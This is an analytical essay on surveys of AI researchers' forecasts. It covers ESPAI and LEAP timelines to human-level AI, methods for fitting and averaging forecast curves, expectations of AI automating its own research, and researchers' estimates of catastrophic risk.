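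The 10% cut-off may also make the results look more sensitive to wording than they are. People like round numbers, so many answers probably fall on exactly 5% or 10%. A respondent who is unsure whether to answer 5% or 10% counts towards the headline share only if they choose 10%, though their opinion is nearly the same either way.

The figures for 2023 and 2024 are both 51%, but they were calculated differently. Portfolio reports that the 2024 figure pools 1,489 answers to all three direct questions. The 2023 figure comes from only one of them, the one with the highest share. A reader comparing the two figures could conclude that nothing had changed, although the median answer to the general question had doubled.

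### The 23% that was not a probability

Wording errors can also occur when someone summarises the results. The Forecasting Research Institute made one when summarising a LEAP question about how panellists will judge AI progress in 2030. The panellists will choose which of three scenarios, slow, moderate or rapid, best matches reality, and the average expert predicted that 23% of them would choose the rapid one.

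The institute first reported this as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would happen. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the panel will only choose the closest of three descriptions, which may still be a poor match. The commenter's more serious objection was that respondents had predicted shares of a vote, not probabilities. In an election, for example, a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote could easily have an 80% or 90% chance of winning.

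Two experts could both write 23% and mean different things. One is certain that 23 of every 100 panellists will call progress rapid, and so sees no chance that the panel as a whole will favour the rapid scenario. The other thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that every panellist chooses "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. The institute's original wording fits only the second expert.

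If respondents gave the average share they expected, the figure can still be read as the chance that a panellist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid".

The institute accepted the criticism and in November 2025 changed its report and the forum post *Introducing LEAP* to give 23% as the expected share of panellists. The old version was still circulating the next month, when the blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025) wrote that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance".

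### Asking without suggesting an answer

All the questions so far are closed, meaning the organisers choose the topic and the form of the answer. In an open question, respondents write whatever they like. The University College London team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3,718 people answered. The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer.

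No single worry dominated. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and the effect on jobs at 7.1%. Only 3% named existential risk. The team separately counted worries about keeping AI under human control, at 4%, but even the two together come to only about 7%.

Different samples can hardly explain the whole difference between that 3% and ESPAI's third to a half, but both results can be true. Suppose 100 researchers all give extinction a 10% chance, but 97 of them worry more about misinformation because it is already happening. Only 3% would name extinction if asked an open question about their biggest worry, but all 100 would give it at least a 10% chance if asked how likely it is.

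ESPAI's own results suggest that many researchers do think this way. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, 83% saw cause for substantial or extreme concern in AI making it easier to spread false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

The London survey also shows how much a list can influence answers. Given a list of possible harms, respondents most often ticked disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime, but only 4% wrote about privacy in response to the open question. Many researchers evidently care about how companies use personal data when prompted, but few consider it their greatest worry.

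O'Donovan and colleagues object that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had special access to the future and doesn't let them describe risk in their own terms. They have a point, because a percentage doesn't show whether a respondent has held a view for years or invented the number a moment ago, and the effects of the answer format suggest that many numbers are invented on the spot.

But they also read too much into their own result when they take the 3% as a sign that researchers see AI as a "normal" technology and not as a potential superintelligence. The other 97% may include both people who think extinction is impossible and people who put its probability at 20%, and a question about the single biggest worry doesn't distinguish between them. Asking the same people both questions, with the open one first, would show how many of those who name misinformation also give extinction a 10%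 chance.

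## How separate answers are combined into one forecast

The best-known result of the 2023 ESPAI, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, is an aggregate forecast, meaning a single curve or date calculated from many people's answers. It combines answers from 1,714 people, about half of whom named years while the rest gave probabilities. In the rounds up to 2023, AI Impacts turned each person's answers into a curve, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

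### Fitting a curve to three answers

A respondent might give HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. These were the median answers in 2023 among respondents who named years. AI Impacts needs a smooth curve *F*(*t*) that passes close to these three points and gives the probability that HLMI arrives within *t* years.

Grace and colleagues use the gamma curve:

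*F*(*t*) = (1 / Γ(*a*)) ∫₀^(*t*/*b*) xᵃ⁻¹ e⁻ˣ dx

The shape *a* determines whether the probability rises at once or after a slow start, and the scale *b* stretches the curve along the time axis. Γ(*a*) is the same integral taken to infinity, so dividing by it makes the curve climb from 0 towards 1. A computer then looks for the *a* and *b* that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

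(*p*₁ − *F*(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − *F*(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − *F*(*t*₃))²

A curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years comes close to the answers of the respondent above. It gives a probability of 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 88% at 50.

Curves are needed to combine an answer of "20 years" with an answer of "30%". The fixed years also differ between questions, at 10, 20 and 40 years ahead for HLMI but 10, 20 and 50 for FAOL. This difference began as a mistake in an earlier round, and the organisers kept it for consistency. "In 10 years" also means a different calendar year in each round.

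The gamma curve is harder to defend. It suits a waiting time, since it puts no probability in the past, but with only two adjustable numbers it can't fit every set of three points exactly. It also always climbs to 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view of someone who sees a 30% chance that HLMI never arrives. The earlier papers never justified the choice, as Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data that AI Impacts published.

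He found some very bad fits. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. In terms of odds, that turns 9 to 1 into about 7,000 to 1. Part of the trouble is the squared error, which treats a miss of five percentage points as equally serious everywhere. Going from 50% to 55% barely changes the odds, but going from 94% to 99% multiplies them by six. Adamczewski prefers to minimise the log loss, which penalises a curve heavily for being nearly certain where the respondent was not:

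−Σ [*p*ᵢ log *F*(*t*ᵢ) + (1 − *p*ᵢ) log(1 − *F*(*t*ᵢ))]

He judges that the squared error produces extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data. Yet the aggregate hardly changed when he switched to log loss, or when he tried other standard curves, such as the Weibull, and even his own curves, which pass exactly through all three points. His curves are proprietary and he had little reason to play down their effect, since the software behind them is a paid product.

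Adamczewski doesn't fully understand why the bad fits matter so little. The worst misses were at the 10% or 90% point and not in the middle, which probably helps. The raw answers also suggest that the curves don't distort the 50% date much. Respondents who gave probabilities for HLMI put the chance, on average, at 34.7% within 20 years and 54.6% within 40 years. A straight line between those two figures reaches 50% after about 35 years, compared with 34 years for the fitted curves.

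### Averaging the curves

For each future year, AI Impacts takes the mean of everyone's probabilities:

*F̄*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*

The headline date is the year in which *F̄*(*t*) equals 0.5.

An example shows how this differs from averaging dates. Suppose three researchers put the 50% point for HLMI at 5, 20 and 100 years from now. Each answer is represented by an exponential curve (a gamma curve with a shape of 1), so the chance of arrival is the same every year if HLMI hasn't arrived yet. For a researcher whose 50% point is *m* years away, the probability that HLMI arrives within *t* years is *F*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*).

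| Years from now | Researcher with 5 years | Researcher with 20 years | Researcher with 100 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 16% | 3% | 23% |
| 18 | 92% | 46% | 12% | 50% |
| 60 | 100% | 88% | 34% | 74% |
| 100 | 100% | 97% | 50% | 82% |

The averaged curve reaches 50% after about 18 years. The median of the three dates is 20 years and their mean is about 42, so researchers could report any of these figures as the forecast from the same three opinions.

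An extreme answer moves the averaged curve much less than it moves the mean of the dates. If the most sceptical researcher says 1,000 years instead of 100, the mean of the dates rises from 42 to 342 years, but the averaged curve reaches 50% only four years later, after 22 years instead of 18. Even if that researcher says "never", the curve reaches 50% after 23 years. A person's probability for a given year can't fall below zero, which limits how much any one sceptic can delay the result.

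This is why, in 2023, AI Impacts could enter "never" as 100 million years without affecting the forecast. In 2022 it had used the latest year that anyone else gave. Averaging the years directly would have produced a useless forecast. Adamczewski reports that, among people who named a year for a 50% chance of FAOL, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years. With roughly 390 people in that group, three entries of 100 million would be enough to produce a mean about that large.

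### Mean or median

Instead of the mean probability for each year, one could take the median. In the example, the middle curve is always that of the researcher with 20 years, and the two methods give these waits:

| Method | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three curves | 2 years | 18 years | 175 years |
| Median of the three curves | 3 years | 20 years | 66 years |

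The 50% dates are close, but the 90% dates are more than a century apart. The mean rises early because of the most confident researcher and then levels off because of the most sceptical one. Adamczewski found the same pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four named occupations in the 2023 data. The median always began below the mean and later overtook it, so it gave a narrower range of dates.

He uses the median but says he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. He likes it mainly because it gives the same result whether one takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. With the mean, the result is either 18 or 42 years, depending on whether one averages the probabilities or the years.

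Some forecasters recommend taking the geometric mean of the odds (for two numbers, the square root of their product) instead of averaging probabilities, because an ordinary average barely reflects differences between small probabilities. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the average is still about 5%, but the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%.

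That makes sense only if people who write 0.1% really mean it, and Adamczewski couldn't apply the method directly to ESPAI anyway. Many respondents gave 0% or 100%, and a single 0% among ordinary probabilities makes the result zero. Capping extreme values avoids this, for instance by treating every probability below 1% as 1%, but the result then depends heavily on where the cap is. He found that the ordinary mean roughly matches a geometric mean with caps at about 10% and 90%. He considers those caps extreme, since the survey itself asks people when their probability would reach those two levels.

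### What moved the date to 2073

Adamczewski departed most from the published analysis by treating HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pooling the answers. Because fewer people had answered the FAOL question, he resampled their answers until both questions had equal weight.

| Forecast from the 2023 data | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, as published | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
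| FAOL, as published | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, with Adamczewski's settings | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His own table has 2110 as the middle date for FAOL, but 2116 is the published figure.)

The 50% date is 26 years later than the published one for HLMI. Almost all of that difference must come from pooling the questions, because his methods gave each question nearly the same 50% date as before when he kept them apart. Using the median matters for the 80% date. Averaging the two published curves would have put that date between 2110 and 2843, but his is 2103. The 2843 date is so late because an average can't reach 80% while more than a fifth of respondents stay near zero.

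He argues for pooling because he thinks readers will remember one date whatever the researchers do, and usually choose the earlier one. He checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 preprint. Six gave a date only for HLMI, one gave dates for both HLMI and FAOL, and none gave a date only for FAOL. He adds that AI Impacts already pools the two answer formats, though they also produce very different dates.

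That comparison is only partly convincing. The two answer formats clearly concern one event, but if some respondents read FAOL as including adoption, 2073 combines answers to two different questions. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in this change. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents his report as evidence of later forecasts. That is fair to readers who had heard only the HLMI date, although no expert had moved to a later forecast.

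AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a blog post by Ben Weinstein-Raun, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, announces Adamczewski's report and contains no separate calculation. It also points to the report's open-source code, which lets anyone repeat the analysis with other settings. Before that, an analyst had to run notebooks by hand in an order that nobody had written down. Small details of the analysis can also affect the forecast. Changes to the code and data cleaning had already moved the 2022 survey's date for HLMI from 2059 to 2060.

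### Sampling error and disagreement

AI Impacts' charts show a narrow band around the average curve, labelled a 95% confidence interval. In the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues produced it by bootstrapping. A computer draws respondents at random from those who answered, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has as many as the real survey, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. It averages their curves, repeats this 10,000 times, and marks the range containing the middle 95% of the averages for each year.

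The band shows sampling error, which is how much the average might have differed if chance had produced a different set of respondents. It says nothing about how far those respondents disagree. In 2023, the people who gave a probability for HLMI within 20 years had a mean of 34.7%, but the middle 70% of their answers ran from 4% to 75%. If the standard deviation was about 30 percentage points, which is roughly what such a spread implies, then with 837 people the margin of error for the mean is

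1.96 × 30 / √837 ≈ 2 percentage points.

The survey measures the average opinion to within about two points, but many individual answers differ from that average by 30 points or more. Surveying four times as many people would halve the margin of error but leave the range of opinion as wide as before. Grace and colleagues warn that the band around the average narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because the sample grew, not because researchers agreed more.

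Adamczewski replaced the band with the range of the middle half of respondents. In his pooled forecast, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%. By 2103, the middle half ran from 25% to 100%. The middle 95% of individual curves covered almost the entire chart. He concedes that some of this spread comes from the different wordings rather than real disagreement.

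Respondents are especially divided on FAOL. Their probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form large clusters near 0% and near 100%, so an average in between describes very few of them. Many respondents don't seem to expect such wide differences. When AI Impacts asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot".

The average curve also mixes disagreement between researchers with each person's own doubt. If half of all researchers were certain HLMI will arrive in 10 years and the other half were certain it will take 90, half the field would be badly wrong. Yet the average curve would be the same as if every researcher thought 10 and 90 years equally likely.

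None of these ranges is a margin of error around the actual date of HLMI. If every AI researcher replied, there would be no sampling error, but they could still all be wrong in the same direction. The bootstrap also only resamples the answers received, so it can't reveal a bias in who replied or an effect of the question wording. Estimating how far an aggregate is likely to be from the truth requires evidence of how far off earlier forecasts of this sort were.

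## How fast researchers expect AI to progress

Between 2016 and 2024, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI's combined forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 to 2042. Almost all of that change came after the 2022 round.

### The ESPAI dates since 2016

| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away at the time | Change in the date since the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
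| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | – |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 1 year earlier |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 13 years earlier |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 5 years earlier |

Accounts of the 2022 round differ by a year. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the first report of the results, gave 2059. Grace and colleagues later revised this to 2060, but Portfolio, the source of the 2042 date, still lists 2059 for 2022.

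The wait until a forecast date gets shorter as time passes, even if the forecast doesn't change. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote that the timeline had become about eight years shorter since 2016, because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. Six of those years reflect the passage of time, so the forecast date moved only about two years earlier. Similarly, Portfolio stresses that the wait fell by 27 years between 2016 and 2024, from 45 years to 18. Eight of those years reflect the passage of time, and the other 19 are a real change in the forecast.

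The two large changes each took about 14 months. Researchers answered the 2022 survey in the summer, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the next survey in October 2023. The timing suggests that ChatGPT and its successors changed people's minds, but AI Impacts didn't ask respondents why their forecasts differed from earlier ones, and most respondents had never given an earlier forecast.

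### Changed minds or changed respondents

The dates could also have moved because different people answered each round, but most versions of this explanation fail.

The four venues that AI Impacts added in 2023 can't explain the 13-year change, because researchers from the old and new venues gave nearly the same HLMI dates. An influx of newcomers to the field can't explain it either, because experience made no significant difference to the dates.

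Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave HLMI dates 11 years earlier than the others. If their share of the sample rose by 10 percentage points, the combined date would move roughly one year earlier. Their share would have had to rise by about 45 points to produce the five-year shift between 2023 and 2024, and no change in their share could produce a 13-year shift.

The latest change is also unlikely to be due to chance. The average probability of HLMI rises by about one percentage point a year around the date when it reaches 50%, so an error of two points moves that date by about two years. If the same proportion of respondents saw the HLMI question in 2024 as in 2023, around 1,000 people answered it, and the margin of error on the difference between the two rounds is two or three years, about half the five-year change.

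A change in who chose to reply is harder to rule out. The response rate dropped sharply in 2024, and researchers who expected fast progress may have become more willing to answer. This could explain part of the five-year shift, but it is a much weaker explanation for the 13-year shift, because the response rate fell only slightly between 2022 and 2023.

So researchers probably did change their minds, especially between 2022 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues add that prediction markets and models based on computing power have also moved towards earlier dates. They consider this agreement stronger evidence than any one method could give. But the methods are less independent than this implies, because researchers read the same forecasts and news as everyone else.

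### The delay before publication

Researchers answered the latest ESPAI in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026. In October 2025 it still listed them as "coming soon".

Because of the delay, Sarma and colleagues gave 2047 as the date from the most recent large survey when they reviewed AGI forecasts for RAND in early 2026. The organisers had collected newer answers about a year earlier, and those answers pointed to 2042.

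The 2042 forecast may be out of date. If it had kept moving earlier at the pace of the last two rounds, five years every 14 months, it would have reached about 2034 or 2035 by the time the results came out. It may not have, since the 2016 to 2022 figures show that the forecast can also stay still for years.

Some prominent forecasters have changed their forecasts since then. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who wrote in the autumn of 2026 that an intelligence explosion now seemed likely to happen in 2027 "after all". But the magazine chose its quotations from the most alarmed people in a small community, so they aren't evidence of what the typical researcher thinks.

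### What LEAP's experts expect

A more recent forecast comes from the eighth wave of LEAP, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists about AGI and defined it as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The standard is human performance in 2025.
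- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

A precise definition is useful because people use the term "AGI" loosely. In a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already existed. The institute is not entirely consistent either, since a footnote to its summary describes the milestone as beating "top human performance", which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

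Panellists estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance, and the median year was 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It would be natural to read this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, but the 50% applies only to futures in which AGI arrives before 2100. To get the overall probability, it has to be multiplied by the chance of being in one of those futures:

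P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

| Year | Experts' probability, assuming AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The superforecasters' figures also give a chance of about 40% by 2047.

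This is an approximation, because it multiplies two medians that may come from different people. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 95% and, if it comes at all, the chance that it comes by 2050 at 20%, 50% and 90%. If the person most confident about AGI also expects it soonest, and the least confident expects it latest, their median probability of AGI by 2050 is 40%, the same as the product of the medians. Other pairings give medians from 25% to 47.5%. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

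Oddly, these dates are later than ESPAI's. The LEAP experts' date is about 15 years after ESPAI's 2042, but it should be earlier for two reasons. LEAP's AGI has to do only non-physical work and can cost more than a person, while HLMI must do every task more cheaply than a person. LEAP's experts also answered 16 months later, after further rapid progress.

Part of the gap may come from the requirement that most of a panel agree, since some panellists could keep disputing AGI for years after it arrived. Another possible reason is that ESPAI tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. But the most likely reason, given the gap between ESPAI's dates for HLMI and FAOL, is that LEAP's definition refers to occupations. The LEAP date falls between those two dates.

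### How the same panellists changed their views

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can track changes in their views more directly than ESPAI can. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from LEAP's first wave, nine months earlier. The question was about AI's impact on society by 2040, not the date of AGI, so the answers can't show whether panellists now expect AGI sooner.

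Panellists divided their probability among levels of Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by how much they change society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("century"), agriculture at level 9 ("millennium") and the rise of humans at level 10 ("epoch").

| Group | Average expected level, summer 2025 | Average expected level, spring 2026 |
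|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The comparison covers the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both waves. The experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39, which brought the two groups closer together. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely outcome in the first wave and "technology of the century" in the second.

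The changes in forecasts were modest given how quickly AI advanced over those nine months. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, and 15% moved up by more than one level. The average rose even though 11% moved down by more than one level.

In the spring wave, experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will reach level 9 or 10, equal to or greater than agriculture's. Their median answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. One figure is a mean and the other comes from medians, so they aren't exactly comparable, but some experts apparently think AI could transform society as much as agriculture did, even before most of the panel would call it AGI.

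### Whether AI will speed up its own development

Such forecasts depend heavily on whether AI will take over AI research. If it does, each generation of systems could help build the next one faster, a process called an intelligence explosion.

In the 2016 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues put a version of this argument to respondents. It held that once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. They asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct:

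| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

Half the respondents considered it unlikely or quite unlikely. But if each answer is taken as the middle of its range, the average probability is about 43%, which is high for such an extreme outcome.

The 2016 respondents gave a median 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of HLMI, and a median 80% chance that it would do so within 30 years. On this view, the change would take decades, giving people much more time to react than an intelligence explosion would.

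Surveyed researchers expect the AI researcher's job to be automated in about 80 years, 35 years after they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). This gap between their forecasts for tasks and for jobs makes their views on an intelligence explosion hard to interpret.

By 2023, automating individual parts of AI research seemed much closer. Grace and colleagues found that respondents that year gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to download and fine-tune a large language model on its own by 2028. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for some purpose, is routine work in AI research. Respondents could expect it to be automated within five years and still think, without contradiction, that automating the choice of worthwhile experiments would take much longer.

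### The METR pilot

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot to find out what evidence would convince forecasters that AI was about to speed up its own development. They recruited 10 superforecasters and 8 people METR calls experts, who had experience in AI research or in forecasting AI. Only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science, and METR warns that they do not represent AI experts in general.

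The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast. The organisers measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a developer uses twice as much computing power and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

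For progress to be three times as fast, the yearly growth factor in effective compute would have to much more than triple. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would have grown a millionfold in six years. To match that in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold each year.

| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

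Both groups thought growth in physical computing power was unlikely to speed up. They thought the most likely source of rapid gains was post-training, the work developers do on a model after its main training run.

METR concludes that seeing how AI performs on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement. The medians do converge, but only because the superforecasters' median changed. The experts' median hardly changed, perhaps because they already expected AI to reach that level or because they didn't think that would be enough for a threefold acceleration. A median of eight answers is also not very stable, since it is the midpoint between the fourth and the fifth.

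Neither the experts nor the superforecasters thought they would learn much from better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many of them already expected AI to master it by 2027. The experts said a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI can replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

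The largest disagreement was about the consequences. The organisers asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when told to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would change energy use massively. Superforecasters were divided on whether it implied AGI, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the most extreme outcomes.

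According to Mother Jones, METR reported on 5 November 2026 that AI development at Anthropic was already moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. The estimate is based on test scores rather than effective compute, so it can't be compared directly with the pilot's results. Outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the most important data.

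### Interviews about automating AI research

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 people invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked for other firms or non-profits.

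The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as a process in which AI builds better AI ever faster until it no longer needs human help. Most participants were willing to discuss this as a natural consequence of automating AI research, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself this way. But many had looked for obstacles, and technical reasons to doubt explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews. The participants may also be unusually open to the idea, because Field and colleagues found some of them by searching for papers on the subject.

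Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a research project under human direction, and finally runs whole projects by itself. They disagreed about how hard the last step would be. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder. A PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, and that even people with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. Two participants said that AI can easily produce ideas but has trouble rejecting the bad ones.

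The other main obstacle was computing power, which came up in 11 interviews. Faster thinking helps less if testing every idea still means waiting for an expensive experiment. Some participants saw this as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent an explosion altogether. Five mentioned a shortage of data.

Participants also said what evidence would change their minds. Coding ability was the most concrete evidence they named, and several participants cited METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. One company researcher said that if the trend holds, "you can put it on a calendar", and estimated that 40-hour tasks were about five doublings away.

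Some researchers may see this evidence later than others. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to reserve for their own staff any models that can do AI research, and a fifth expected companies to release such models to the public. If companies do reserve them for staff, most of the published authors who answer ESPAI will make their forecasts without having used the most relevant models.

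### Academics and company researchers

The clearest split in the interviews was between researchers at companies and those at universities. Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought that steady improvement of current methods could lead to automated AI research. The academics were more divided, and several thought automating AI research would take conceptual breakthroughs.

Field and colleagues heard several explanations for why company researchers expect faster progress than academics do. Company researchers said they had repeatedly seen objections to forecasts of rapid progress turn out to be wrong, and that their managers encouraged discussion of self-improving AI. Academics described a culture in which criticism earns respect and talk of an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crank. People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to leave universities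 for these companies, and the companies have investors to impress. Of these explanations, only the repeated failure of objections is a reason to trust company researchers' forecasts more.

The split also has exceptions. A professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while a researcher at a leading company expected the change to be gradual. With seven people on one side and nine on the other, replacing a few volunteers could have changed the result. Field and colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort the transcripts by position, and report no check of how consistently different people would have sorted them.

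Other evidence points the same way but doesn't compare the two groups directly. Portfolio notes that LEAP's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, compared the company's staff with US adults and found that 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while 5% of US workers expected this of their own jobs.

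Part of that second gap may come from differences in the work people do, since current AI is much better at writing software than at nursing or plumbing. Also, not all Anthropic employees are researchers.

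## How researchers judge the risks and what pace they want

In the 2024 ESPAI, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%, up from 16.2%. Yet respondents worried more about false information than about catastrophe, and they split evenly on whether AI should develop faster or slower.

### Extinction or disempowerment

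These estimates cover both human extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The latter would presumably leave people alive but with no say over their future, for instance if AI systems ran the economy and the armed forces and nobody could take back control.

Respondents give one number for both outcomes, so the results don't show how likely they think each one is. A researcher who answers 10% may see a 9% chance that machines end up in charge and a 1% chance that they kill everyone, or the reverse. So it is wrong to report that researchers see a one-in-ten chance of AI wiping out humanity. Portfolio makes a similar point and reports the organisers' warning that even experts may judge an unprecedented event badly.

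Portfolio also gives the spread of the 1,489 answers to all three versions of the question, which had a mean of 18.2%. About half the answers (49%) were below 10%, a quarter were at least 10% but below 25%, and 26% were 25% or higher. That last group contributes the most to the mean. If the lowest half averaged 3% and the next quarter 12%, they would contribute about 4.5 points, and the top 26% would have to average about 53% to contribute the other 13.7. Under other assumptions, the top group's average could be as low as 27% or as high as 60%. In any case, about a quarter of respondents think a catastrophe is much more likely than the median respondent does.

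The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the change since 2023. Because so many researchers answer in round numbers, the median can jump straight from 5% to 10%. If 51 of 100 researchers answer 5% and the other 49 answer 10%, the median is 5%. If two of them then switch from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, but the mean rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

In the survey itself, the mean rose by 2.1 points. If half of the 1,489 answers were to the general version, and the standard deviation was about 24 points in both rounds, the margin of error on the difference is

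1.96 × 24 × √(1/1,321 + 1/745) ≈ 2.2 points,

so a rise of that size could be due to chance.

Researchers' risk estimates have also changed less than their timelines. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers as a group came to expect HLMI 14 years sooner, but their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome did not rise.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some critics think asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea of AI as an existential threat. Critics also think that speculation about the distant future distracts people from present problems such as discrimination, loss of privacy and weaker labour rights. The wording may well have raised the percentages, but respondents to the same survey still ranked several more familiar harms well above catastrophe as concerns.

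### The ranking of concerns

AI Impacts also listed scenarios for the next thirty years and asked how much concern each one deserved. Portfolio reports these shares for "substantial" or "extreme" concern, with a single range for the three scenarios in the middle:

| Scenario | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
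| Dangerous groups obtain powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian regimes control their populations | 69–72% |
| Growing inequality | 69–72% |
| A powerful AI has badly set goals | 46% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 43% |

This ranking reflects concern rather than expected harm, and people may feel more concern about a near-certain harm than about an unlikely but far worse one. Its thirty-year limit also matters when comparing it with the general extinction question, which has no time limit.

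Experts who rated severity produced a different list. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. A Delphi study questions the same people in each round and normally shows them the group's earlier answers so they can reconsider. The experts expected the five most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive pressure, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information.

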